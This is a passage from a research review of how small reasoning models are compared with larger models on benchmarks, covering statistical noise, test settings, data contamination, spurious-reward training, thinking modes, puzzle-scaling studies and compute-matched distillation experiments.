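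Comparing two models on the same questions cancels some of the noise, because both get the same mix of easy and hard ones. Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models score around 50% with one attempt per problem, their scores must differ by about 11 points to pass the usual 5% significance test. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging many attempts lowers that to between 2 and 4 points. Readers of a published table can't do this, because it gives only overall averages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a 2024 paper on the statistics of model testing, recommends at least printing the standard error and the number of questions with each score.

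### Repeated runs and test settings

In the 64 runs by Zhu and colleagues, the 32-billion-parameter student scored from 60.0% to 83.3% on AIME 2024 and from 61.1% to 75.8% on GPQA Diamond. The runs differed only in their random sampling, so a developer who ran each test once could have published either extreme.

Fixing the random seed, the number that initialises the sampling, makes a result repeatable but no more accurate. With one seed, the 14-billion-parameter student scored 76.2% on AIME 2024 and the 32-billion-parameter student scored 70.0%. Over 64 runs with varying seeds, the larger student averaged 2.6 points higher.

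Zhu and colleagues also changed one setting at a time and measured how far the average scores of R1's four Qwen students moved.

| Setting changed | Test | Largest shift for each student, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the letters labelling the options | GPQA Diamond | 7.3 to 12.3 |
| Position of the right answer | GPQA Diamond | 3.2 to 8.6 |
| Version of the problem set | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0.8 to 3.9 |
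| Instruction before or after the question | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0.0 to 2.0 |
| Running the model on two processors instead of one | All three | 0.2 to 1.5 |

Some versions of AIME include diagrams as code and others leave them out, and the students usually did better with the code. Scores shift more on GPQA Diamond, and the shifts matter more there because the gaps between models are small. Zhu and colleagues' baseline always listed the right answer as option A. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 67.4% in that arrangement, compared with the 62.1% that DeepSeek published. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's published 65.0% lies between the two, so the order of the options may decide which model appears to be ahead. Claude might also score higher in that arrangement, and only a test of both models under identical conditions would show which does better.

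### Problems the models had already seen

A benchmark is contaminated for a model if its questions were in the model's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by giving models the first part of a problem and letting them continue. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question about perfect powers of 2 exactly as it appears in MATH-500, then solved it. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a different question. The table shows how often each model, given the first 60% of a problem, reproduced the rest word for word. AMC is another US mathematics competition, and LiveMathBench is a collection of problems, used here in its May 2025 version.

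| Problem set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when shown only the first 60% of the text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. It had evidently seen many of these problems. If it were simply good at guessing how problems end, its score would not have dropped sharply on newer sets.

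This matters for the comparison with large models because DeepSeek built R1's 7-billion-parameter student on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That student's 55.5% on AIME 2024 may therefore partly reflect memorisation. The same may be true of the 22.3% that DeepSeek reached by reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released six months after the exam. Wu and colleagues report similar memorisation in Qwen3.

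### Spurious rewards

Separate experiments raise the possibility that reasoning training improves scores without teaching any mathematics. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on a public set of mathematics problems, varying only the rule for giving rewards. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, and the table shows how many points it gained.

| What earned a reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
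|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| The original model's most common answer | +27.1 | – |
| A specific wrong answer | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| Nothing: rewards assigned by coin toss | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Any answer placed in a box | +13.8 | +10.3 |

Random rewards raised MATH-500 scores nearly three-quarters as much as correct rewards did. But in Llama 3 and OLMo 2, an openly documented model family from the Allen Institute for AI, random and wrong rewards mostly left scores flat or lowered them.

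Shao and colleagues traced much of Qwen's gain to its existing tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training, it did so in 65% of answers, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share containing code to over 90%. Forcing each answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised Qwen's score from 49.4% to 64.4% without further training, but cut the score of Llama 3.1 8B by more than half.

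Rewards assigned by coin toss should cancel out on average, so it is less clear how they can strengthen a model's habits. In a revision from February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping rule, which typically stops an update from raising a token's probability by more than 20%. Wu and colleagues explain that a token with a probability of 0.85 can never reach that limit, because a 20% rise would take it above 1, but less likely tokens do reach it. Over many random updates, the rule would therefore favour whatever the model already tended to write.

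Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and performance often improved with clipping switched off, whereas Shao and colleagues had found that scores without clipping rose or fell by chance. Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems, because mistaken rewards then do less damage. As evidence, they used random rewards to raise the MATH-500 score of R1's 8-billion-parameter Llama student from 65.6% to 76.6%, before the run became unstable and performance collapsed. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain as much. They conclude that contamination cannot explain the gains, but they also report that the Llama student's base model and teacher both show signs of contamination on MATH-500, which weakens the argument considerably.

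Wu and colleagues favour contamination as the explanation. They generated new arithmetic problems, each a random expression with a set number of steps, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them at a time. Because exact decimal answers are hard to get, they gave partial credit for close ones. Correct rewards brought steady improvement, random rewards brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. This shows that spurious rewards don't help on every task, but it doesn't fully establish whether they help elsewhere because the model has memorised the problems or because it is already good at that kind of maths, since the model also starts out weak at long decimal arithmetic.

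*Probe with Participation Trophies*, an October 2026 study of random-reward training, trained an earlier and a later checkpoint of one OLMo 2 model on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, and the outcomes differed. Lucky rewards for good answers cannot explain that difference, so it must come from the checkpoints themselves. *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, a January 2026 analysis of the model's internal layers, describes a switch from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. But it treats any question the model gets right only after training as leaked, which assumes much of what it sets out to show. *Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review, considers the cause still open.

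A simpler objection is that the reported starting scores may be too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower scores for the models before training than official or standardised tests had. In several cases, the starting model, when properly tested, scored higher than the trained one. Wu and colleagues saw the same problem in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored much lower when they wrapped each question in the official chat format. Much of its apparent gain from training only returned it to the score it had reached without that format.

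These explanations can all be partly right, and under any of them, a published 20-point gain by a Qwen model on MATH-500 is weak evidence of better reasoning.

### New and altered problems

Spurious rewards had far less effect on scores on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the training data was collected for every model that Shao and colleagues used. The rewards other than the correct one changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Small reasoning models lead larger standard models on that exam by much more.

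The models distilled from R1 came out in January 2025, a few weeks before the exam, so they can't have been trained on it. DeepSeek-V3 and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o also came out too early to have been trained on it. The distilled models' scores below come from Zhu and colleagues, and the other two models' scores come from Alibaba's Qwen3 tables.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Share of score kept |
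|---|---|---|---|
| R1 student, Qwen 1.5B | 31.2 | 23.7 | 76% |
| R1 student, Qwen 7B | 54.4 | 40.0 | 74% |
| R1 student, Qwen 14B | 69.2 | 52.0 | 75% |
| R1 student, Qwen 32B | 71.8 | 56.6 | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.2 | 28.8 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 11.1 | 7.6 | 68% |

Every model scored lower on the newer exam. If the small models had relied on memory more than the large ones, they should have lost a larger share of their scores, but they lost slightly less. The most likely explanation for the drop is that the 2025 problems were harder for all the models. The 7-billion-parameter student model still scored five times as high as GPT-4o.

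AIME 2025 is a weaker check on Qwen3, which Alibaba released about three months after the exam. AIME 2026 is an even weaker check on VibeThinker-3B, which appeared several months after that exam. The model's LeetCode results, however, came from newer problems.

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar benchmark questions, so it was not just reciting stored answers. But when they told the same problem as a different story, the model stopped writing code to solve it. It had apparently learned a method that works on new numbers but is triggered by familiar wording.

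### Which gaps survive

The next table applies the standard-error formula to some of the gaps between small reasoning models and larger models answering without long reasoning. The calculation treats each score as a single run and ignores that both models answered the same questions, so it probably overstates the noise. A gap of more than about twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance.

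| Test | Small reasoning model | Larger model | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic (1,000 puzzles) | Qwen3-14B, 88.5 | Qwen3-235B, 37.7 | +50.8 | 1.8 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-14B, 70.4 | Qwen3-235B, 24.7 | +45.7 | 11.5 |
| AIME 2025 | R1 student 7B, 40.0 | GPT-4o, 7.6 | +32.4 | 10.2 |
| AIME 2025 | R1 student 7B, 40.0 | DeepSeek-V3, 28.8 | +11.2 | 12.2 |
| AIME 2024 | R1 student 1.5B, 28.9 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 16.0 | +12.9 | 10.6 |
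| AIME 2026 | Qwen3 4B, 70.0 | Gemma 4 31B, 80.0 | −10.0 | 11.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | Qwen3-14B, 64.0 | Qwen3-235B, 62.9 | +1.1 | 4.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | R1 student 32B, 62.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 65.0 | −2.9 | 4.8 |

The ZebraLogic gap is far too large to be noise. Contamination is also an unlikely cause, because the two Qwen3 models had the same pretraining data, so any puzzles in it should have helped both. For the same reason, contamination is unlikely to explain Qwen3-14B's lead on AIME 2025, although that exam has only 30 problems. The 7-billion-parameter student's lead over GPT-4o also holds on problems that neither model had seen.

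The smaller AIME gaps could be chance. These include the 1.5-billion-parameter student's lead over Claude, one of the most striking results in DeepSeek's table, and Gemma 4's lead over the smaller Qwen3 4B. On GPQA Diamond, gaps of a few points are too small to rank the models, since they are smaller than their standard errors and reordering the answer options can change a score by more. Larger science gaps are unlikely to be chance. For example, Kimi K2.5's 17-point lead over VibeThinker is more than four times its standard error.

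## The same model with and without reasoning

Comparing the scores of models from different developers cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models may also differ in size and pretraining. Two kinds of comparison hold these fixed. The first is between two models trained from the same base model, one with standard training and one with reasoning training. The second is between a single model's scores with its thinking mode on and off.

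### V3 and R1

DeepSeek built V3, R1 and R1-Zero from the same base model. R1-Zero is the version trained by reinforcement learning alone. The scores below come from the paper *DeepSeek-R1*. IFEval measures how often a model obeys explicit instructions, such as a word limit, and Chinese SimpleQA tests factual recall in Chinese.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
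| LiveCodeBench | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| MMLU-Redux | 89.1 | 85.6 | 92.9 |
| SimpleQA | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 68.0 | 66.4 | 63.7 |
| IFEval | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |

R1 scores twice as high as V3 on AIME 2024, but only 12 points higher on GPQA Diamond and five points higher on SimpleQA. Memorised problems cannot explain the gain in mathematics, because R1 also beat V3 on AIME 2025, which took place after R1's release. R1 solved an average of 11.3 of the 15 problems, and V3 solved 3.3. R1's advantage is largest in mathematics, smaller in science and smallest in recall. Small reasoning models also do best against large standard models in mathematics, followed by science and then recall. R1 and V3 are the same size, so the pattern between them must come from differences in their training and in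 what they write.

Reinforcement learning alone produced nearly all the gain in mathematics. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and R1, which also learned from example solutions, scored only two points higher. R1-Zero also answered 30.3% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 20.1% for the base model. R1-Zero's training rewarded correct solutions to reasoning problems, so it probably learned few new facts and instead became better at recalling facts the base model had already stored.

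The same training made the model worse at following instructions. R1-Zero scored below the base model's 58.6% on IFEval, and R1 recovered only because DeepSeek went on to train it on general requests. R1 still trails V3 by 2.8 points, but this could be chance, since the gap is about 1.3 standard errors on a test of roughly 540 prompts. R1 also scores 4.3 points below V3 on Chinese SimpleQA. But it lost 3.2 points in its last training stage, which added rewards for helpful and harmless answers, so the long reasoning may not be the cause.

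### Qwen3 with thinking on and off

V3 and R1 differ in both their training and the length of their answers. A Qwen3 model can answer with or without reasoning using the same parameters, so switching modes changes only what it writes. Alibaba first trained its largest Qwen3 models to reason, then fine-tuned them on a mixture of long-reasoning examples and direct answers. A flag in the prompt selects the mode, and in non-thinking mode the response starts with an empty reasoning block. The smaller models learned both modes from the larger ones. The table gives scores from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* for three sizes. In Arena-Hard, another model judges the answers to difficult user requests.

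| Test | 4B, off | 4B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on | 235B, off | 235B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic | 35.2 | 81.0 | 29.2 | 88.8 | 37.7 | 80.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 19.1 | 65.6 | 20.2 | 72.9 | 24.7 | 81.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 21.3 | 54.2 | 31.3 | 65.7 | 35.3 | 70.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 41.7 | 55.9 | 54.6 | 68.4 | 62.9 | 71.1 |
| MMLU-Redux | 77.3 | 83.7 | 85.7 | 90.9 | 89.2 | 92.7 |
| Arena-Hard | 66.2 | 76.6 | 92.8 | 93.8 | 96.1 | 95.6 |
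| IFEval | 81.2 | 81.9 | 83.2 | 85.0 | 83.2 | 83.4 |

Thinking raises the 32-billion-parameter model's score on ZebraLogic from 29.2% to 88.8% and adds 14 points on GPQA Diamond. With thinking off, the largest model scores only 2.5 points higher than the smallest on ZebraLogic. On GPQA Diamond it scores 21 points higher, which is more than thinking adds to any of the three models on that benchmark.

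With thinking on, the ZebraLogic score falls from 88.8% at 32 billion parameters to 80.3% at 235 billion. That difference is about five standard errors on 1,000 puzzles, so it is not chance. The larger model's use of only 22 billion parameters per token cannot explain the drop, because Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 3 billion and scores 89.5%. The largest model may have reached the 32,768-token output limit more often, but this has not been tested. Because 3 billion active parameters are enough to score 89%, the test shows little about what further size would add.

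Alibaba can also stop the model's reasoning at a chosen length by inserting an instruction to answer from the reasoning so far. Scores improved consistently as the length limit increased. Since the parameters were the same at every limit, the additional reasoning text must have produced the improvement.

### Reasoning training or extra tokens

These results leave open whether a model needs reasoning training to benefit from extra tokens. GPT-4o, which had no such training, gained very little from extra tokens spread over separate short attempts. In DeepSeek's table, a vote over 64 answers raised its AIME 2024 score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. The same kind of vote raised R1's score more, from 79.8% to 86.7%. If GPT-4o's AIME answers were as long as its answers to DeepSeek's other competition problems, its 64 attempts came to about 45,000 tokens, roughly five times what R1 wrote per problem on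 those other problems. The test cannot show how GPT-4o would have done with one long attempt, because GPT-4o does not normally write one.

Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, instead removed the long reasoning from a model trained to produce it. They took a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 and began each response with a reasoning block that contained only a statement that the thinking was finished, so the model went straight to its written solution. They call this NoThinking. They also tested Qwen-32B-Instruct, a standard model with the same architecture.

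On MiniF2F and ProofNet, two sets of theorems to prove in formal languages, the student did about equally well with and without reasoning, and it clearly outperformed the standard model. Skipping the reasoning used 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. On competition mathematics and programming, skipping the reasoning lowered pass@1, but the gap closed by the largest number of attempts tested, which was 16 or 64 depending on the benchmark. With that many attempts, the standard model also caught up on AMC and a set of olympiad problems, but it stayed well behind on AIME and LiveCodeBench. Reasoning training had therefore changed more than what the student wrote in its reasoning block, since the student still did better than the standard model on several tests when that block was nearly empty.

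Ma and colleagues then limited the number of tokens and forced the student to answer when it reached the limit. With 700 tokens, the student scored 51.3% on AMC without reasoning and 28.9% with it. This mostly shows that unfinished reasoning helps little, because the limit cut the reasoning off long before it would normally end. At around 3,500 tokens, reasoning gave the higher pass@1, while skipping it gave the higher pass@k for two or more attempts. For theorem proving, where a program can pick out a valid proof, many attempts without reasoning outperformed the usual method while using a quarter of the tokens.

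But a model that skips its reasoning block may still reason in the visible answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* that Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode averaged 4,062 tokens on AIME 2024 problems, more than twice as many as the standard model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It also wrote words such as "wait" and "hmm", which the standard model never did. Another language model, used as a judge, detected reasoning in 92% to 100% of the non-thinking answers from three Qwen3 models.

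They also ran a more controlled experiment, training copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 80,000 examples each. One copy was trained only on direct answers, another only on long reasoning, and a third on a mixture of the two, with a switch between modes.

| Training examples | Mode | MATH-500 | Mean tokens | AIME 2024 | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | Non-thinking | 53.1 | 430 | 2.3 | 583 |
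| Mixture | Non-thinking | 77.4 | 2,971 | 5.0 | 854 |
| Mixture | Thinking | 86.1 | 4,539 | 29.3 | 12,615 |
| Long reasoning | Thinking | 86.7 | 4,341 | 33.3 | 12,325 |

On MATH-500, the mixed model in non-thinking mode scored 24 points higher than the model trained on direct answers, but it wrote seven times as much. On AIME, its non-thinking answers stayed short and its score was barely better. In this experiment, then, reasoning training helped mainly when the model wrote at length. The comparison is imperfect because the long training examples came from R1 and the direct answers from another collection, so they may also have differed in quality. Some of the extra text was unnecessary, since Wang and colleagues later used a revised training recipe to cut non-thinking answers on MATH-500 from 1,085 tokens to 585 while maintaining accuracy.

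### The Illusion of Thinking

Unlike competition problems, puzzles can be made gradually harder while everything else about them stays the same. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely debated study from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used four puzzles of adjustable size to compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and R1 with V3. They allowed up to 64,000 tokens, sampled 25 answers for each puzzle at each size, and checked every move with a simulator.

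The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of n disks. The solver moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, the solver swaps n red and n blue checkers on a line, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. In Blocks World, the solver moves stacked blocks into a new arrangement.

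The results depended on the size of the puzzle. On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better, even when the others could use the same number of tokens on extra attempts. Both kinds scored zero on the largest puzzles, though the reasoning models solved somewhat larger puzzles before they failed.

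The medium range matters most for the question of new capabilities, because the standard models did not catch up there even with repeated attempts. On MATH-500, by contrast, Shojaee and colleagues found similar pass@k with and without thinking at equal token budgets. The gap was wider on AIME 2024 and wider still on AIME 2025. Either reasoning helps more on harder problems, or the standard models had benefited from memorised answers on the older tests. Human contestants scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, which is evidence against the explanation that models did worse in 2025 because the problems were harder.

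The reasoning models also started writing less near the puzzle size at which they began to fail, although most were well below their token limit. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help on the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, so the models had trouble carrying out the steps even when they were given the method.

### Objections and later tests

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by Claude Opus, argues that output limits explain the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 13 disks does not fit into 64,000 tokens. But most models failed before nine disks, where the solution needs only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models chose to stop early, citing one output that broke off "to avoid making this too long".

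In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues replied that the mistakes came too early for output limits to explain them. Solving eight disks takes 255 moves, and the first illegal move typically came at around the 40th. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the test with up to eight disks and found no truncated answers. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. Its success rate still dropped at around eight disks. Output limits may explain failures on the largest stacks, but not why failures begin on smaller ones.

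Small errors on individual moves explain more of the apparent collapse. A solver that makes each move correctly with probability p completes a puzzle of m moves with probability p^m. R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time, which corresponds to an error on about 0.7% of moves. At that rate, it would solve 43% of seven-disk puzzles but only 3% of nine-disk puzzles. A low, constant error rate would look like a sudden collapse because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

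Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random sampling caused the errors by having R1 always choose its most probable token. It did worse, failing every eight-disk puzzle, so randomness was not the main cause. A constant error rate does not fit all their results. Claude made its first mistake within 50 moves with 12 disks but got past 100 moves with 10. It reliably solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. The Tower of Hanoi is a textbook example, so Claude may have seen many more solutions to it in training than to River Crossing.

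Lawsen correctly pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet the original study counted the models' answers to these puzzles as failures. Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable puzzles and noted that most models had already failed at three pairs. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably transported 100 pairs in a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work. The number of moves is therefore a poor way to compare the difficulty of different puzzles.

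Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Nearly all the answers were correct and took under 5,000 tokens, though there were few trials. For anyone who needs a solution, the program is more useful than a list of 32,767 moves. But the dispute was about whether a model can follow the algorithm reliably for hundreds of steps, and writing down a well-known algorithm doesn't show that.

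Newer models still failed as puzzles grew. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 on nine types of puzzle. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% once a puzzle passed a certain size. Utsho and colleagues interpret abrupt drops as evidence of pattern matching because they expect the accuracy of a model following an algorithm to decline gradually. But their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi, which is the same p^m, predicts an abrupt drop for a solver that follows the algorithm with occasional slips.

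Language models can produce very long solutions when a system around them controls the errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that divides a long task into small steps for language models. MAKER solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi without an error, which takes just over a million moves, far more than any single answer could hold. This supports the view that models fail on this puzzle more because errors accumulate than because they don't know the method. However, the result depends on the whole system and does not show that one long chain of thought could do the same.

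### Where thinking adds little

Some tasks gain almost nothing from long reasoning. In the Qwen3 table, thinking adds between 0.2 and 1.8 points on IFEval and slightly lowers the largest model's score on Arena-Hard. On easy puzzles, long reasoning can waste computation or hurt performance. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude often reached a correct solution early in its reasoning and then continued to explore wrong ones.

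Thinking also changes few moral judgments. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral dilemmas, three times each with and without thinking, and compared each model's majority verdicts. Thinking changed between 1% and 9% of them. On the 21 dilemmas where the models had disagreed without thinking, the average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten with thinking on. These dilemmas have no answer key, so more agreement does not necessarily mean better judgment.

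The study also reveals a problem with comparing thinking modes. Each provider offers different controls, and similar-sounding settings produced very different amounts of reasoning.

| Model | Setting changed | Mean reasoning tokens per answer | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Thinking off, then on with a limit of 1,024 tokens | 33 | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Effort "none", then "medium" | 84 | 6% |
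| Gemini 3 Flash | Level "minimal", then "low" | 532 | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Reasoning off, then on | 912 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Reasoning off, then on | 2,639 | 9% |

Qwen3.5 wrote 80 times as many reasoning tokens as Claude, so a small effect of thinking in Claude may only reflect how little it reasoned on these questions. Gemini's "minimal" level does not turn reasoning off completely, and Madur could not use the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro because its lowest level was "low". Comparing one model's modes is still informative, but a ranking of providers by how much thinking helps would also reflect how much reasoning each setting produces.

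### What "non-thinking" now means

Reasoning training has also changed the models that developers label as non-thinking. In August 2025, Alibaba replaced the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which could switch between thinking and non-thinking modes, with separate instruct and thinking variants. The table compares the scores Alibaba reported for the instruct variant, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, with those of the earlier Qwen3 models.

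| Model | GPQA | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, non-thinking | 41.7 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 55.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 62.0 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, non-thinking | 62.9 | 24.7 |

The new instruct model outscores the earlier 4-billion-parameter model's thinking mode on science, and in mathematics it achieves more than half of the gain that the earlier model got from thinking. It also nearly matches the first Qwen3-235B in non-thinking mode on science and scores almost twice as high in mathematics. The new model is still labelled "non-thinking", but that label describes only the response format, not how the model was trained or how long its answers are. A small model's lead over a larger "non-thinking" model can therefore depend as much on which release of the larger model is used as on reasoning. To separate these effects, researchers would have to report how many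 tokens each model wrote and what reasoning training it had received.

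## Training experiments that hold size or compute fixed

Comparing a Qwen3 model with its thinking mode on and off keeps size fixed, but the model has had the same reasoning training in both cases. To measure what that training adds, and whether the same resources would achieve more if used for a larger standard model, researchers have to train models of several sizes on the same questions, both with and without reasoning. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scale or Reason?*, a revised version of their September 2025 paper *When Does Reasoning Matter?*

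### One teacher and two sets of answers

The teacher, Qwen3-235B, answered 1.6 million prompts twice, once with thinking on and once with it off. About 1.3 million prompts covered general knowledge, common sense, code and mathematics, and the other 300,000 covered only mathematics. The students were Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. At each size, one copy became a standard model by learning from the answers given with thinking off, and another learned from the reasoning answers. Both copies had the same base model, teacher and prompts, so any gap between their scores comes from the kind of answer they imitated.

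The teacher's direct answers still contain some working. For a problem about a limit, its direct answer was 1,417 characters long and its reasoning answer was 11,225. For a problem about the integer solutions of xyz = 2003, the lengths were 2,806 and 26,747. The experiment therefore compares long reasoning with short working. A student trained on answers with no working would probably have done worse in mathematics.

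Boizard and colleagues first tested the students on 12 benchmarks in four groups, then added tests in law, code and physics. The table summarises the original four groups, and its last column compares the compute a reasoning student uses per answer with that of a standard student of the same size.

| Tests | Effect of reasoning data | Share of reasoning data at which gains level off | Compute per answer |
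|---|---|---|---|
| General, multiple choice | Lowers the 0.5B student's score; small or inconsistent gains for larger students | 25% | 10 to 15 times |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 3B reasoning student close to 14B standard student | 75% | – |
| General, open-ended | 3B reasoning student close to 14B standard student | Still rising at 100% | About 7 times |
| Mathematics, open-ended | 3B reasoning student close to 14B standard student | Still rising at 100% | About 7 times |

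A reasoning model matched or came close to a standard model nearly five times its size on everything except general multiple choice. This removes most of the doubts about the published comparisons, because the two models learned from the same teacher and came from the same model family. Memorised problems are also unlikely to explain the result, because any in Qwen2.5's training data should have helped the larger model too.

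The smallest student models gained less than larger ones. When Boizard and colleagues gave students a second round of training on mathematics alone, those below 1.5 billion parameters lost some of what they had learned in the first round, and the 0.5-billion-parameter student got worse overall. Students trained only on mathematics needed about 1.5 billion parameters to benefit from reasoning data when tested on mathematics. To benefit on general tests, they needed 7 billion for multiple-choice questions and 14 billion for open-ended ones.

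### The ranking at equal compute

Reasoning answers are 5 to 20 times longer than direct ones, so training on them and generating them both take more compute. Boizard and colleagues therefore plotted accuracy against compute to find the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other tested model beats on accuracy without using more compute. Standard students were on or near the frontier in most cases. For a fixed amount of compute, a larger standard student would usually be a better choice than a smaller reasoning one.

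On open-ended mathematics, a 3B reasoning student roughly matches the accuracy of a 14B standard student. If reasoning takes seven times as much compute per answer, the 3B student uses as much compute as a 21B standard student, or 1.5 times as much as the 14B one. On general multiple-choice questions, a 1.5B reasoning student would use as much compute as a standard student of 15 to 22 billion parameters, for little or no gain.

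The results for larger students are harder to interpret. In their revised summary, Boizard and colleagues report that reasoning reaches the frontier on open-ended tasks at 7 billion parameters and above. They were more cautious in their original analysis, where they reported that reasoning students approached the frontier as their size increased, and that confirming a benefit beyond 7 billion parameters would require students larger than 14 billion.

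The costs support the cautious version. At seven times the compute, a 7B reasoning student costs as much per answer as a 49B standard student, and a 14B one as much as a 98B standard student. The experiment included no standard student above 14 billion, so a large reasoning student could reach the frontier simply because it had no competitor at its cost. To estimate how larger standard students would do, Boizard and colleagues fitted the curve

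accuracy = α + β(1 − exp(−γx^δ))

where x is the compute per answer and the highest possible value, α + β, cannot exceed the teacher's accuracy. The fitted curves flatten earlier for standard students than for reasoning students. However, a curve with four adjustable parameters fitted to five students is weak evidence about a model several times larger than any of them.

Training on both direct answers and reasoning answers often used training compute better than training on only one kind. Students trained only on reasoning answers never reached the frontier for training compute in the original study, but students trained first on direct answers and then on reasoning answers did. Most of the gain in accuracy came with 25% to 50% reasoning data. Shuffling the two kinds together made training less stable, and once reasoning answers made up more than half the data, the students abruptly began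 to reason at length on everything.

Wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones, so Boizard and colleagues tried cutting off each student model's answers at a fixed length. This reduced compute but also lowered accuracy. Doubling the limit from 16,384 to 32,768 tokens improved scores on some mathematics tests.

### What the experiment leaves out

Boizard and colleagues count the compute for training a student and generating its answers, but not the compute the teacher uses to write the training data. With 22 billion active parameters, the teacher needs about 44 billion FLOPs to write one token. Training a 3B student on that token takes about 18 billion, because training a model takes roughly three times as much compute per token as generating with it. Including the teacher would make reasoning data look even more compute-intensive, although many students can be trained on the same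 teacher answers.

The compute totals also leave out pretraining, and including it would have the opposite effect. Even at 10,000 tokens each, 1.3 million answers come to 13 billion tokens, while developers pretrain models like these on trillions. Pretraining a 14B model takes nearly five times as much compute as pretraining a 3B model on the same text, and that difference is far larger than all the compute used for distillation. So the finding that standard students make better use of training compute applies to developers who start from an existing base model. A developer building both models from scratch could save compute by training the smaller one to reason.

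The study also did not use reinforcement learning, which may give different results from distillation. Nearly all its evidence comes from one teacher model, though Boizard and colleagues ran a smaller check with an Nvidia teacher and Google's Gemma 3 students of 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters.

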